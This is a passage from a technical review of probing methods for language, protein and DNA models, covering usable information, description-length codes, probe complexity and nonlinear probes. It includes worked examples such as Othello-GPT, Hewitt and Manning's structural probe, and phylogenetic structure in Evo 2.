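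Researchers who care about ease of extraction also disagree about which probes to measure it with. Pimentel and Cotterell call it arbitrary to allow only linear probes, and prefer to limit the data. *Conditional probing* treats the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the representation stores the property. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue that a probe should have the same form as the model component that would read the information. They now write that probing "only makes sense with some constraint on probe complexity", because contextual representations hold as much information as the sentence.

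Pimentel and colleagues use the example of the attention head, the part of a transformer that compares tokens at different positions. They trained a new head, built like the model's own, to reconstruct a sentence's grammatical tree. English trees carried an estimated 31.2 bits of information on average, and the head could extract 28.0 bits from BERT's best layer, 27.7 from ALBERT's and 25.5 from RoBERTa's. It extracted far less from an untrained model. A more restricted probe, similar to ones in earlier work, extracted at most 23 bits. The researchers then examined the heads that BERT had learned in pretraining and found that none produced attention weights that closely resembled the trees.

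## Can the effort a probe needs be measured?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues called for a definition of "ease of extraction" in 2020, and several groups published ways to measure it that same year. Some measure how well the best probe in a fixed set predicts. Others measure how many labels a probe needs, or how complex it has to be, to predict well. None of them requires a researcher to choose a single probe size, but each depends on other choices.

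### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a reader. The reader may use any probe in a chosen set V, which they call a predictive family. Each probe f turns an input x into probabilities over the labels. The family must also let the reader ignore the input and give the same probabilities every time. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that the family can reach, or approach:

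H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f in V} E[−log₂ f[x](y)].

V-information, or usable information, is the improvement over the family's best prediction without the input:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors of a number, with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, the quantity is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

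Processing can increase V-information, although it cannot increase mutual information. Let a and b be two fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and let the label be 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. No flat boundary separates the two labels, and the best logistic regression on a and b gives each label a probability of 1/2 for every input, so the linear V-information is 0 bits. Suppose a network adds a third coordinate that equals 1 when a and b differ and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression can then predict the label with almost no loss, and the linear V-information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such a step as making existing information more usable without creating any.

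Restricting the family also makes the quantity easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N labelled examples differs from the true V-information by at most

4R_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

R_N is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its members can fit random noise on N examples, and B is a limit on the size of the log probabilities. For many families both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so using four times as many examples halves the bound.

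The guarantee is of little use when the family is too flexible for the data. The theorem's estimate comes from fitting and scoring the probe on the same examples. On 300 proteins in two equal classes, an unpenalised linear probe on ESM-2 vectors would give an estimate of 1 bit even for random labels. Scoring on held-out proteins avoids this, but the result may be too low because the trained probe may not be the best member of the family.

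Information that is hard for one family of models to use may be easy for another. Xu and colleagues trained features to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, using three datasets common in fairness research. Networks from other families could usually extract more information about the attribute than networks from the family used in training.

### Sending the labels as a code

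Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure effort in bits. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, and it gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.2 bits when p is 0.87. The total is the probe's cross-entropy summed over the labels. But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so a fair count has to include the bits needed to give it to him.

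Their online code does this without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the form of the probe, its random seed and its training procedure. Alice sends the first t₁ labels at the uniform rate of log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both then train a probe on those labels and, because everything else is the same, they end up with identical probes. Alice uses hers to encode the next block, Bob uses his to decode it, and both train again on all the labels sent so far. They continue until Bob has every label. The codelength is

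L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_i(y_{t_i+1}, …, y_{t_{i+1}} | x_{t_i+1}, …, x_{t_{i+1}}),

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels, and S is the number of blocks. The probe predicts each block before training on it, so memorising old labels shortens the code only if it helps with new ones.

Suppose 1,000 proteins have binary labels, and Alice sends the labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The table compares the same kind of probe on two representations, A and B.

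| Block | Bits per label, A | Total, A | Bits per label, B | Total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 labels | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 200 labels | 0.3 | 60 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 600 labels | 0.2 | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |
| All 1,000 | | 330 | | 450 |

Both probes finish at 0.2 bits per label, so comparing their final performance would show no difference. The code for B is 120 bits longer because the probe on B learned less from the first 200 labels. A uniform code would take 1,000 bits for either.

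Voita and Titov also use the online code to estimate how many bits are needed to describe the model. If a probe trained on all 1,000 labels needs 0.2 bits per label, the labels alone account for 200 bits. The other 130 bits for A and 250 bits for B are needed because the trained probe isn't available from the start. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives this interpretation some theoretical support. It proves that a similar excess, called prequential regret, is an upper bound on the description length of a trained network's parameters, measured against the parameters that the same algorithm would tend to produce from those inputs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly divides data in general into the structure that an observer with limited computing time can find and the part that looks random to that observer.

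Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, counts the weights explicitly. Alice sends a distribution β over the weights instead of exact values:

L = KL(β‖α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ_i log₂ p_θ(y_i | x_i).

The first term is the length of the code for the weights, relative to a prior α that both sides agreed on, and it is shorter for weights that do not need to be precise. Their prior favours removing units, so training also prunes the probe. They started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each on the first contextual layer of ELMo, the text model that Hewitt and Liang probed. The pruned probe kept 55 and 35 hidden units for part of speech, but 272 and 260 for the control task with a random label for each word.

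### Codelengths for random labels and random encoders

On ELMo's layer 0, which represents each word without its context, an ordinary MLP probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the control task needed an online code of 302 kilobits, against 173 for the real one, because the probe could memorise the random labels only when trained on a large share of the data. Accuracy ranked these two tasks in the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings, while codelength ranked them correctly in all ten. Codelength also ranked ELMo's two contextual layers in the same order across five random seeds, whereas their order by accuracy changed with the seed.

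Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a version whose weights above layer 0 were random. The next table shows accuracy in per cent and online codelength in kilobits for the first contextual layer. The last column gives the codelength for layer 0.

| Task | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, random | Code, pretrained | Code, random | Code, layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 | 462 |
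| Type of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Dependency label | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 | 175 |
| Named entities | 95.0 | 93.5 | 27 | 35 | 40 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 84.4 | 212 | 365 | 381 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 | 60 |
| Relation between two nouns | 75.2 | 69.1 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 15.9 |

The pretrained encoder had a shorter code than the random encoder on every task. Much of this difference also appears in the error rates, although Voita and Titov say that accuracy does not adequately reflect it. On part-of-speech tagging, the random encoder made almost twice as many errors (4.3% against 2.2%), but its code was only 1.5 times as long. The ratio of codelengths was clearly larger than the ratio of error rates on only two of the seven tasks, phrase type and noun relations. The control tasks are therefore better evidence that codelength adds information beyond accuracy.

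They also report that random layers gained less than half as much from context as pretrained ones, which is true of the compression ratio (the length of a uniform code divided by the codelength). In bits saved relative to layer 0, however, the random encoder had 62% of the pretrained encoder's gain on part of speech and 68% on dependency labels. Both encoders used ELMo's trained word vectors, so the comparison measures only what pretraining the layers above them added.

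Codelength does not always separate models. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) computed it for versions of CoVe, another text encoder, and found that models with a wide range of pretraining losses had indistinguishable codelengths, although better models generally had shorter ones. The method also requires categorical labels, so it does not apply directly to a numerical property such as the temperature at which a protein unfolds.

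A codelength also depends on how the probe learns. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the online code has no explicit penalty for complexity, so the training procedure determines the codelength. A large probe that learns from few labels can have a shorter code than a small one that needs more.

### How many labels, and for what loss?

The gap between two codelengths becomes smaller relative to their totals as the dataset grows. If the example above had 10,000 more labels, each adding 0.2 bits to both codes, the codes would grow to 2,330 and 2,450 bits. The code for A would be only 5% shorter than the code for B, compared with 27% before.

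Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, explain this with a curve of a probe's expected loss on new data, L(n), against the number of training labels, n. An ordinary test loss is the height of this curve at one value of n. An estimate of mutual information depends on its height as n goes to infinity, and the codelength is the area under it up to n. They propose to fix a target loss ε instead, and to measure what it takes to reach it:

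sample complexity = the smallest n with L(n) ≤ ε,

surplus description length = Σ_n max(0, L(n) − ε).

With a target of 0.3 bits per label, the worked example gives these values.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss, bits per label | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Online codelength, bits | 330 | 450 |
| Labels needed to reach the target | 200 | 400 |
| Surplus description length, bits | 90 | 210 |

The last two rows stay the same however many labels arrive later, provided the loss does not rise above the target again.

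Whitney and colleagues tested this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task. The code for layer 0 was 12% shorter than the code for layer 1 with 461 labelled words, but layer 1 had the shorter code, by 43%, with 474,838. Their own measures, with a target loss of 0.1, did not rank the layers on the small dataset and showed only that every layer needed more than 461 labels. On the large dataset, layer 1 needed 237,967 labels to reach the target and layer 2 needed 474,838, while layer 0 never reached it.

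Although layer 0 led only early on, it may be the best choice for a laboratory that will never have more than 461 labels. Whitney and colleagues accept that ordinary validation is reasonable when the amount of data is fixed.

The choice of target loss can also reverse a ranking. In one of their theoretical examples, the label is the parity of some of the input's bits, meaning whether an odd number of them are 1. One representation is the raw bits, and the other is a copy of the label that is wrong, say, 10% of the time. A probe trained on the copy can reach a loss of 0.47 bits almost at once but can never improve on it. A probe that solves linear equations can find the exact rule from the raw bits once it has enough examples. The copy therefore ranks first at a target of 0.5 bits but second at a target of 0.1. An ordinary MLP probe might need far more examples to find the parity rule, so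 the results also depend on the learning algorithm, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge.

For research benchmarks, they recommend training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as the target. In the protein example, the measure would be how many labels a probe on ESM-2 needs to match the validation loss of a large network trained on the raw sequences.

### Accuracy against complexity

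Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, measure accuracy and complexity separately. They train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a frontier. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and one probe reaches 80% accuracy at a complexity of 0.2 while another reaches 85% at 0.6. A third probe with 82% at 0.7 is not on the frontier, because the second is simpler and more accurate. The area under the frontier, or hypervolume, is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.66. Pimentel and colleagues advise researchers to publish the whole curve alongside this number.

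For linear probes, they measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix W and by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For MLPs, they shuffled the training labels among individual words and recorded how accurately the same kind of probe could fit them. They computed this accuracy on the training data, so it directly measures how much the probe can memorise.

When complexity is measured by the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors beat multilingual BERT for predicting part of speech at every level in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task, since looking up each word in a dictionary built from the training labels gives between 72% and 87% accuracy, depending on the language.

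The complexity measure may also have contributed. A probe needs smaller weights when the vectors are larger, so the nuclear norm depends on the vectors' scale. Training also adjusted the one-hot representation's word vectors along with the probe, and the norm of W does not count what training added to them.

They then tried a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on. When they used shuffled labels to measure complexity, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25, slightly below fastText's 0.27. The curves show whether an advantage holds for simple probes, complex ones or both, which a single codelength can't show, but researchers have to choose a definition of complexity to use them.

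### Averaging over possible probes

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, use Bayesian model evidence to balance fit against complexity. With a prior P over the probe's weights θ, the evidence is the average probability that probes drawn from the prior assign to the full set of labels y, given the representations X:

p(y | X, P) = ∫ p(y | X, θ) p(θ | P) dθ.

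A prior that allows only very simple probes may include none that fit the labels well, but if it allows probes that can fit any labels, only a small share of them will fit the actual ones. For example, a prior that made all 2³⁰⁰ labellings of 300 proteins equally likely would give the actual labelling a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰. This corresponds to a code length of 300 bits, the same as a uniform code.

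The evidence is closely related to the online code. By the chain rule of probability,

−log₂ p(y | X, P) = −Σ_i log₂ p(y_i | y_1, …, y_{i−1}, X, P).

This is the length of an online code that encodes one label at a time and predicts each label by averaging over all probes, weighted by how well they fit the earlier labels.

Immer and colleagues chose the prior with the highest evidence separately for each representation. The options were a linear probe and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units. The method automatically tuned the penalties on large weights. Across 28 text tasks, the best probe was usually nonlinear for individual words and pairs of words, but linear for two of the four sentence tasks. For those two, the evidence was barely higher than for random vectors, perhaps because averaging the word vectors of a whole passage had lost information the task required.

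Random representations never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. But this baseline was easy to beat, because it used a new random vector for every word in every sentence and so contained no information. An encoder with random weights would be a harder baseline because it keeps much of the information in its input. Among the pretrained representations, fastText had higher evidence than BERT for predicting tense and for every word-level task in Turkish, while BERT had higher evidence for dependency labels in all six languages.

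The evidence depends on the prior, and *Pareto Probing* warns that researchers can always "hack" a prior to favour certain probes. Choosing the best prior from a set reduces this problem, but researchers still have to choose the set. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) adds that the evidence measures how much a representation helps with a task but does not test any explanation of how it helps.

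### When test items repeat training items

Researchers turned to codelength partly because accuracy sometimes failed to separate pretrained encoders from random ones. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, attribute much of that failure to the datasets. They examined 17 text datasets and counted the test items that a probe could get right by memorising, because they also occurred in the training data with only one label. These made up 98% of one part-of-speech test set, 71% of a named-entity set, and 3% of a set of relations between nouns.

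They removed these items from the test sets and compared BERT and RoBERTa with randomly initialised versions of the same models. On the remaining 2% of that part-of-speech test set, an MLP probe scored 83.0% with pretrained BERT and 28.0% with random BERT. The drops they report imply scores of about 97% and 80% on the full test set, so filtering widened the gap from 17 points to 55. Random encoders lost more accuracy than pretrained ones on 11 of the 17 datasets. After filtering, the accuracy of a linear or MLP probe was enough to distinguish pretrained from random encoders on almost every dataset, without measuring codelength.

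The result does not directly explain the small gaps Voita and Titov found. Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised the whole model, while Voita and Titov's random ELMo kept its trained word vectors, which may help a probe with words missing from the training data. The filtered test sets also consist mostly of new or ambiguous words, so they measure accuracy on a small and difficult part of the language.

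Ray Choudhury and Kalra also argue that codelength may be unnecessary for large datasets. Describing a simple probe with p parameters, trained on n labels, takes approximately (p/2) log₂ n bits, whichever encoder produced the vectors. The three-class linear probe on ESM-2 has 3,843 parameters, so with 2.8 million labelled residues it would take about 41,000 bits to describe. At 0.5 bits per label, the labels would take 1.4 million bits. The probe's share is small and is the same for any two encoders with vectors of the same size, so it would not change their ranking.

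But the online code measures how many bits learning takes instead of relying on this formula, and that number can differ between representations even when p and n are the same. In the worked example, it was 130 for A and 250 for B. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say their paper is not a general criticism of codelength probes.

### Uses on biological models

No study appears to have computed a codelength or V-information for a protein or DNA language model. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025) comes close, because it uses a regression model's loss to measure the information in ESM-2's residue vectors. The study repeated a protein's sequence several times in the input and used the resulting vectors to predict the amino-acid probabilities that ESM-2 gives when one residue is masked at a time. The loss rose with the number of copies,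 and it rose more than it did with appended random sequences. The study concludes that repetition reduces the information in the vectors. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the result shows a reduction in the information that this regression model can use, and a different model might still be able to use the rest.

*Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (2024) estimated the mutual information between the ProtTrans5 vectors of interacting proteins. The estimate was higher for ligand-receptor pairs than for kinases (enzymes that modify other proteins) and their targets. It measures how much the vectors reveal about interactions, not how many labels a probe would need to predict them.

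Xu and colleagues applied V-information to gene activity, using 660 simulated measurements of 20 genes to predict which genes regulate which others. With cubic polynomials as the family, V-information predicted the links better than four standard estimators of mutual information. This may be partly because V-information, like regulation, can differ between the two directions, while mutual information is the same in both.

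An online code for secondary structure would be easy to compute. At log₂ 3 bits per residue, a uniform code for the dataset of Joeres and colleagues would take about 4.4 million bits. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, which would be about 15 proteins here, or 2,800 residues. Each protein, and ideally each protein family, should stay within one block. Otherwise, the code could be short only because the probe recognises relatives of earlier proteins.

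With 300 proteins, 0.1% is less than one protein, so the first block would have to be a larger share of the data. Whitney and colleagues warn that codelengths vary considerably on small datasets because they depend on the order of the examples. To reduce this variation, the researchers average over many samples of the data.

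## What does it mean when a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds?

Codelengths and Pareto curves can show that a nonlinear probe reads a property more easily than a linear one, but not why. The model may store the property in a form that no flat boundary can separate. Alternatively, it may store only simpler facts, which the nonlinear probe combines to compute the property.

### The product of two signs

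Suppose a representation has two coordinates, a and b, each equal to 1 or −1, and the label is their product. The label is then 1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 at the other two points. A linear probe computes s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c and predicts 1 when the result is positive. Whatever the weights,

s(1, 1) + s(−1, −1) = 2c = s(1, −1) + s(−1, 1).

To classify all four points correctly, the probe would need the left side to be positive and the right side to be negative, which is impossible. It can classify at most three correctly. For example, a + b − 1 has the right sign everywhere except at (−1, −1). The product ab classifies all four correctly, and so does an MLP probe with two hidden units, which can compute |a + b| − 1. This equals ab at all four points.

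In practice, a linear probe may not get even three of the four cases right. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) placed two random signs in a 64-dimensional space and trained probes to predict whether they were equal. The linear probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.501, while a probe that could also use squares and products reached 1.000. The labels follow the same pattern as the two coin flips in the previous section, where the best logistic regression did no better than chance.

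Whether this representation encodes the product depends on what "encode" means. Some function recovers the product from a and b, so the representation encodes it in the weakest sense from the first section. But for each of the other 15 ways to label the four points, some function also recovers the labels. With five signs instead of two, there would be more than four billion labellings, and nobody would say that the model represents them all.

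Activations alone cannot show whether a model uses a and b to compute their product. One model might compute a and b as steps towards the product, while another uses them for unrelated purposes and never combines them. If the two models produce the same activations at the probed layer and differ only in what later layers do, any probe will score the same on both.

A linear probe can also fail because of how the label is defined. If a researcher multiplies every label by b, the new label is ab · b = a, and a linear probe can read it perfectly. A similar relabelling changed how researchers interpreted one of the best-known probing results.

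### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It took only the list of squares played as input. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

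Memorised games could not explain this, because the model still had an error rate of only 0.02% in another run, where Li and colleagues removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data. They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, and the best MLP probe on 1.7%. On an untrained copy of the network, the lowest error rates were 26.7% for linear probes and 25.4% for MLP probes. Because the MLP probes did much worse on the untrained copy, Li and colleagues concluded that training had produced a nonlinear representation of the board.

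Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found a neuron that seemed to detect a white disc on square D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and the same pair with the colours swapped on even-numbered moves. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so whether a disc belongs to the player to move may be more useful for its predictions than the disc's colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer, in per cent.

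| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 79.6 | 75.0 |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Not tested | 99.6 |

The linear probe fails because a disc's colour is the product of two signs. Let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. With black as 1 and white as −1, the disc's colour is t × m. If the network stores t and m, no linear probe can compute the colour from them.

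The linear probe still reached 75% to 80% because it could recognise empty squares. In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of squares are empty on average. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76.5% of the time.

Nanda tested the explanation by training a linear colour probe only on one player's moves, which holds t fixed. The probe was nearly perfectly accurate, and it also worked reasonably well on the other player's moves once Nanda swapped its black and white predictions. Nanda suspects that the original MLP probe had read t and m separately and combined them.

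The MLP had to supply only the last multiplication. The untrained baseline could not have revealed this, because the MLP could do that step only on a network that had already done the rest of the computation. The baseline did rule out a probe that works out the whole board from the moves, which is a hard problem.

Editing the activations did not settle the question either. Li and colleagues used their MLP probe to change the board state in the activations, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. The model averaged 2.72 wrong moves without any edit, 0.12 with the MLP method and 0.10 with the linear one. Both methods probably worked because changing a disc's colour while the same player is to move also changes its owner.

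A researcher who relabels the board builds knowledge of whose turn it is into the label, and so does the multiplication in place of the probe. The risk is that someone who tried enough relabellings could make many failed linear probes succeed. In this case, the relabelling has independent support. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even positions at each turn. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also read the relabelled board with a linear probe, with 90.8% accuracy at the first layer and 99.5% at the last, and found that this worked even in a single-layer network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses such probes to check its descriptions of individual neurons.

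Nanda and colleagues' linear probe on a random network scored 34% to 37%, well below the 61.8% they got by always guessing the most likely state of each square. A properly trained probe should at least match that guess, so this baseline is weak evidence of what a random network retains.

Before the result, according to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the MLP probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both papers, expected a truly nonlinear one. Nanda and colleagues take the case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They give a hypothetical example from physics, in which a neuron in a model of gravity holds the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

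### Distances in a sentence's tree

Squared distance is also the basis of a well-known probe for grammar. Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix B that makes the squared distance between two transformed vectors match the distance in the tree:

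d(h_i, h_j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖².

A linear probe on two word vectors cannot compute the distance between the words. The distance from any word to itself must be zero, and the distance between two words must not depend on their order. The only weighted sum of the vectors' coordinates that meets both conditions for all vectors is the one that is always zero.

Squaring the distances also matters. Suppose A links to B and B links to C, and their transformed vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The squared distances are 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C and 2 from A to C, which match the number of links between them in the tree. Without squaring, the distance from A to C is only 1.41. Squared distances can fit any tree exactly if each link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

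Hewitt and Manning trained B on English sentences with known trees. For each new sentence, they built the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and counted how many of its links were correct.

| Representation | Correct links, per cent |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 |
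| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The nonlinear step is the same for every representation, and training adjusts only the linear map B. A high score is therefore more informative than one from an MLP, because it supports a specific claim about how the vectors are arranged. Hewitt and Manning accept that a deep network would probably recover the trees more accurately. They also found that B needs no more than 64 to 128 output dimensions, so the trees take up a small part of the space. The claim is also narrow, because squared distances are not designed to capture the type or direction of each link, as *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out.

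White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tried a more flexible version with the same number of parameters. They replaced the squared distance with

2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²),

which comes from the Gaussian kernel. On multilingual BERT, the share of correct links rose in all six languages they tested, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. A polynomial kernel helped in only two languages, and a sigmoid kernel helped in none. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly, and they note that the Gaussian kernel resembles the formula for attention.

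The formula suggests a different explanation. For any given B, the new distance rises whenever the old one does, so both probes rank the pairs of words in the same order. The method for building the tree uses only that order, so the original probe would recover the same tree as the Gaussian probe if it had the same B. The improvement must therefore come from training, which found a better B. White and colleagues mention a likely reason, which is that the new squared distance never exceeds 2, so training concentrates on nearby words, and these determine the links. The Gaussian probe had the best correlation with all distances in the tree in only two of the six languages.

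### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

Hewitt and Manning based the form of their probe on a hypothesis about trees. Lee and Kondor looked for a general rule for deciding which nonlinear probes are acceptable when there is no such hypothesis.

They start from two models that give identical output scores for every input. A language model computes these scores by multiplying its final vector γ(x) by a matrix Λ. If the second model has γ′ and Λ′, then

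Λ′γ′(x) = Λγ(x) for every x.

Lee and Kondor assume that the first model's final vectors span all d dimensions and that both matrices have rank d. Then Λ′ has a left inverse, and multiplying both sides by it gives γ′(x) = Mγ(x) for a single invertible matrix M. If the scores also include constants, the second model's vectors can be shifted as well, which gives an affine change of coordinates, h′ = Mh + t.

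Since the outputs do not distinguish the two sets of coordinates, Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes should work equally well with either. They therefore require that if the family contains a probe f(h), it also contains f(Mh + t) for every invertible matrix M and every shift t. They also want the probes to be shallow, which they define to mean that the family consists of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions (a finite-dimensional linear space).

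For continuous probes that output a single number, the only nonzero families that meet both conditions are those made up of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives the linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and products of coordinates. A single coordinate x shows why other functions fail. Shifting or stretching x² always gives a combination of x², x and 1. But shifting max(0, x), the usual hidden unit of an MLP, moves its corner, and no finite list of functions can be combined to give every shifted version.

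A full degree-2 probe is large. On an ESM-2 vector it has 821,121 coefficients, compared with 1,281 for a linear probe with one output. Lee and Kondor mostly use a smaller version, which multiplies two linear scores and adds a third:

f(h) = (u·h + b)(v·h + c) + w·h + e.

This "rank-1" probe needs 3,843 numbers and can compute the product of two signs wherever they lie in the space.

MLP probes of a given width meet the theorem's first condition, because their first layer can absorb any affine change of coordinates. They fail the second, because the sum of two such MLPs usually needs a wider one. The theorem therefore does not show that MLP probes depend on the choice of coordinates. Rank-1 probes fail the second condition for a similar reason, although they belong to the larger family of degree-2 polynomials. The theorem also covers only which rules a family contains, not which ones training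 finds, and a penalty on large weights does make training depend on the coordinates.

The argument for affine changes is also exact only at the final readout, where the model turns its last vector into output scores. Lee and Kondor say that middle layers may have different symmetries, or only approximate ones, which might justify other probes. The theorem is therefore at most a guide for probes of those layers.

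Lee and Kondor tested the rank-1 probe on subject–verb agreement in three sizes of the text model Pythia. A subject and verb agree when both are singular or both are plural, so agreement is the product of two signs, one for the number of each word. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical features of single words, then joined the scores for a subject and a verb into a vector of 60 numbers and trained three kinds of head to predict agreement from it. The table shows the AUC of each.

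| Model | Linear | Full degree 2 | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The rank-1 head beat the linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points. The full degree-2 head did worse than the rank-1 head because it overfitted, reaching a training AUC of at least 0.995. The gain also depended on the 30 earlier probes, since linear and bilinear heads on the raw activations scored 20 to 32 points below the rank-1 head.

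This experiment shows unusually clearly what the model supplied and what the probe computed. To keep the probes from recognising sentences, Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb of each pair from different sentences. Pythia never processed the two words together, so it cannot have computed whether they agree. Its vectors encoded whether each word was singular or plural, and the probe's head multiplied the two values.

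### A curved tree of life in Evo 2

A property can also be encoded nonlinearly because the vectors lie along a curve. The two ends of a half circle with a radius of 1 are 2 apart in a straight line but about 3.14 apart along the curve. A linear probe can read a point's coordinates, but the point's position along the curve is a nonlinear function of them.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, found a structure of this kind in the DNA model Evo 2. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes the method and tries to reproduce the result. Goodfire ran pieces of genomes from more than 2,400 bacterial species through the model and averaged each species' layer 24 activations into one vector. It then compared the distances between these vectors with distances on the evolutionary tree.

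To follow the curve, Goodfire linked each species to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through these links. This step uses no evolutionary labels. Goodfire also trained a linear map to a few dimensions in which the angle between two species predicts their distance on the evolutionary tree. The replication used 2,458 species and a map to ten dimensions. The table gives the correlations with evolutionary distance, using Spearman (rank) correlation in the first row and Pearson correlation in the others.

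| Distance between species | Goodfire | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the original vectors | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest route between neighbours | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Angle after the learned linear map | 0.98 | 0.504 |

Goodfire's learned map is linear, and the only nonlinear step is measuring an angle, so the method resembles Hewitt and Manning's. This flat version gave the strongest correlation, so the result does not mean that only a flexible probe can read the tree. The first two rows do not show whether following the curve helped, because a rank correlation, unlike an ordinary one, ignores curvature.

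The replication found the same general pattern but a lower correlation. It tested the learned map on the species used to train it, which should have raised the correlation, while Goodfire tested on whole branches of the tree held out from training. Overfitting therefore cannot explain the lower figure. The replication suggests that the correlation was lower because its species, which came from three portions of a larger dataset, covered the tree less evenly.

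It is also unclear how much of the tree comes from simple statistics of the DNA. Related bacteria tend to use similar codons, the three-letter units that specify amino acids, so a vector of codon frequencies alone would partly follow the tree. The replication did not compare Evo 2 with such a baseline.

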